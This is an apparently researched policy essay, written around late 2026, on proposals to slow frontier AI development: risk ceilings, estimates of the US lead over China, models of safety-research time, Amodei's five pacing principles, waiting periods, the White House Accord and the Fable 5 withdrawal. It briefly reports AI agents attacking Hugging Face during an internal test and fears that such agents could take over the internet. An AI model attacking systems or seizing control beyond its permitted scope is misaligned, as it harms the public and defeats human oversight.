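The Project called a well-run risk ceiling the ideal system in August, but in November it published Westover's case against using one yet. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and Westover expects the assessors would often give it. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. His objection is strong and applies equally to a tax on a small chance of extinction. Compute and a model's age are cruder measures of danger, but an auditor can check them.

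The Project also lists taxes and subsidies as ways to control the pace. A tax on capability research would let the company that expected to gain the most go the fastest, which is a poor way to approach a threshold.

### How long the United States could slow down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take about six months. The difference matters a great deal for a policy whose main benefit is extra time.

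The Project would still act before reaching an international deal. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants to avoid a disaster, and American officials would have learned how to run them by the time a deal was possible. If China raced ahead instead, the United States could speed up again. American companies also can't yet protect their secrets from foreign governments, so if they race to build a very capable model, China might steal it. Slowing down while improving security could even increase the American lead.

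Members of the Project disagree about whether to slow down sharply now. They all favour doing so by the time AI can replace a company's human programmers, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They would start with moderate trials immediately.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about China because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore give up some of its lead and later match China's speed using only some of its chips. Parrack also says that rushing can cause delays, and that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

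This argument depends on American companies keeping their advantage in chips. If China combined the compute of four similar laboratories, the joint project would have more compute than any single American rival. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail.

### Whether the extra time makes AI safer

The economist Li Gan used the Project's figures to test what a slowdown could achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes a ceiling on risk, which fixes the level of danger and lets the length of the delay vary, from a rule about compute or the age of models, which does the opposite. Gan compares this with Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities, but Gan's regulator is uncertain about how much protection safety research will provide, not about the cost of clean-up.

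In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take 17 months even if a company used all its compute for safety research. Development takes 18 months at full speed and China would catch up 12 months later, so the company has 30 months. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan's central estimate, the company would need 34 months, and no rule could both keep the model under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

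When research is productive enough, a company can keep both by spending a year on safety research alone and then developing models at the original speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year the company can match its original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and could use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is 69% as productive as the central estimate, this plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

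Customers would get nothing for 30 months, though. Gan values this loss at only 13% of five years' service, because the service at the end of that period would be much better. The model doesn't cover how a company would survive that long without revenue. If safety research is as productive as the central estimate, a less drastic version with 7.5 months of safety research also leaves a risk of about 8%, and customers lose about 4%.

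Slowing development can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because a company that takes longer to develop its models also spends longer running each dangerous one. With no benefit from safety research, minimum compute shares raise the risk in Gan's scenario from 75% to about 80%, and the limit on which models can do research raises it to about 92%.

Gan also tried ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum compute shares reduced the risk under all of them, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of the limit on research models ranged from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point decrease. These results favour the second option over the third, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks that time gained late is more valuable because more capable AI can do better safety research. An early delay is better if what researchers learn from today's models still protects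 people from later ones, but a late delay can be better if that knowledge goes out of date.

A government also has to decide whether the compute for safety research comes from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), only taking it from capability research delays new models. Which choice is better for customers depends partly on how much of a company's compute already goes to research. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, customers lose less if the extra compute comes from capability research, as it would under the Project's second option.

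### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed rules like those for aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe releases. By September, he wanted to slow development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

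Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety research is productive enough for pacing to work. But nobody has measured how much that research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

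In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law.

| Principle | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee |
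| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | The government and industry stop capabilities from outrunning safety and security |

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and an agency could make the wait much longer. To control the overall pace, Amodei prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers a cap on compute for AI research, for the reasons Westover gives.

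Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the federal rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with both points. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that competitors copy its safety practices, because staying near the front also gives them a reason to race.

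Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons is a good argument against an American stop that lasts longer than the American lead, but a much weaker one against a stop that China also accepts and inspectors can check. The main dispute is whether companies can build such AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States can slow down alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Anthropic would lose heavily from a stop, and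 it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, though the rules Amodei proposes would restrict it too.

### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic has already voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable.

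The AI Futures Project's model gives much smaller delays than these periods might suggest.

| Measure | Projected median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

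Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays a training run by six weeks can lose a good deal of its lead and still barely postpone the danger, because its researchers keep working and start the run with better methods.

Waiting periods have a similar limitation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that a company can continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, so neither would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

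In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop the car. Fourteen days is indeed very little extra time, but it may be more useful as a trial of a rule that a government could later make longer and apply to every company.

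### A voluntary accord and a forced withdrawal

The US government has so far relied on measures much gentler and much harsher than a speed limit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

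The accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outside auditors could still be useful, because a later law on pacing would need people who already know how to check a company's work.

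Three months earlier the government had compelled a developer to restrict its models. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system in which developers could let officials examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew Anthropic could comply only by doing so, and wanted the public model, Fable, off the market.

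Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks said users could get around Fable's safeguards and turn the model into something like a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

Anthropic got permission to restore the models on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured it to do so. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes the result as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the system voluntary in name only. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published the rules, so outsiders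 couldn't tell which models they covered.

The withdrawal shows that the government can take a model off the market within days, which no fine or tax on AI has done. But the government used a law meant for something else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that export controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model and that Congress put them into law. Companies could then find out in advance what would get a model withdrawn, and officials would have less room to punish a company they disliked.

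Clear criteria for withdrawing models still wouldn't limit the pace of development. The June order restricted who could use two finished models, but it didn't limit how quickly Anthropic could build the next one. Such an order also wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.
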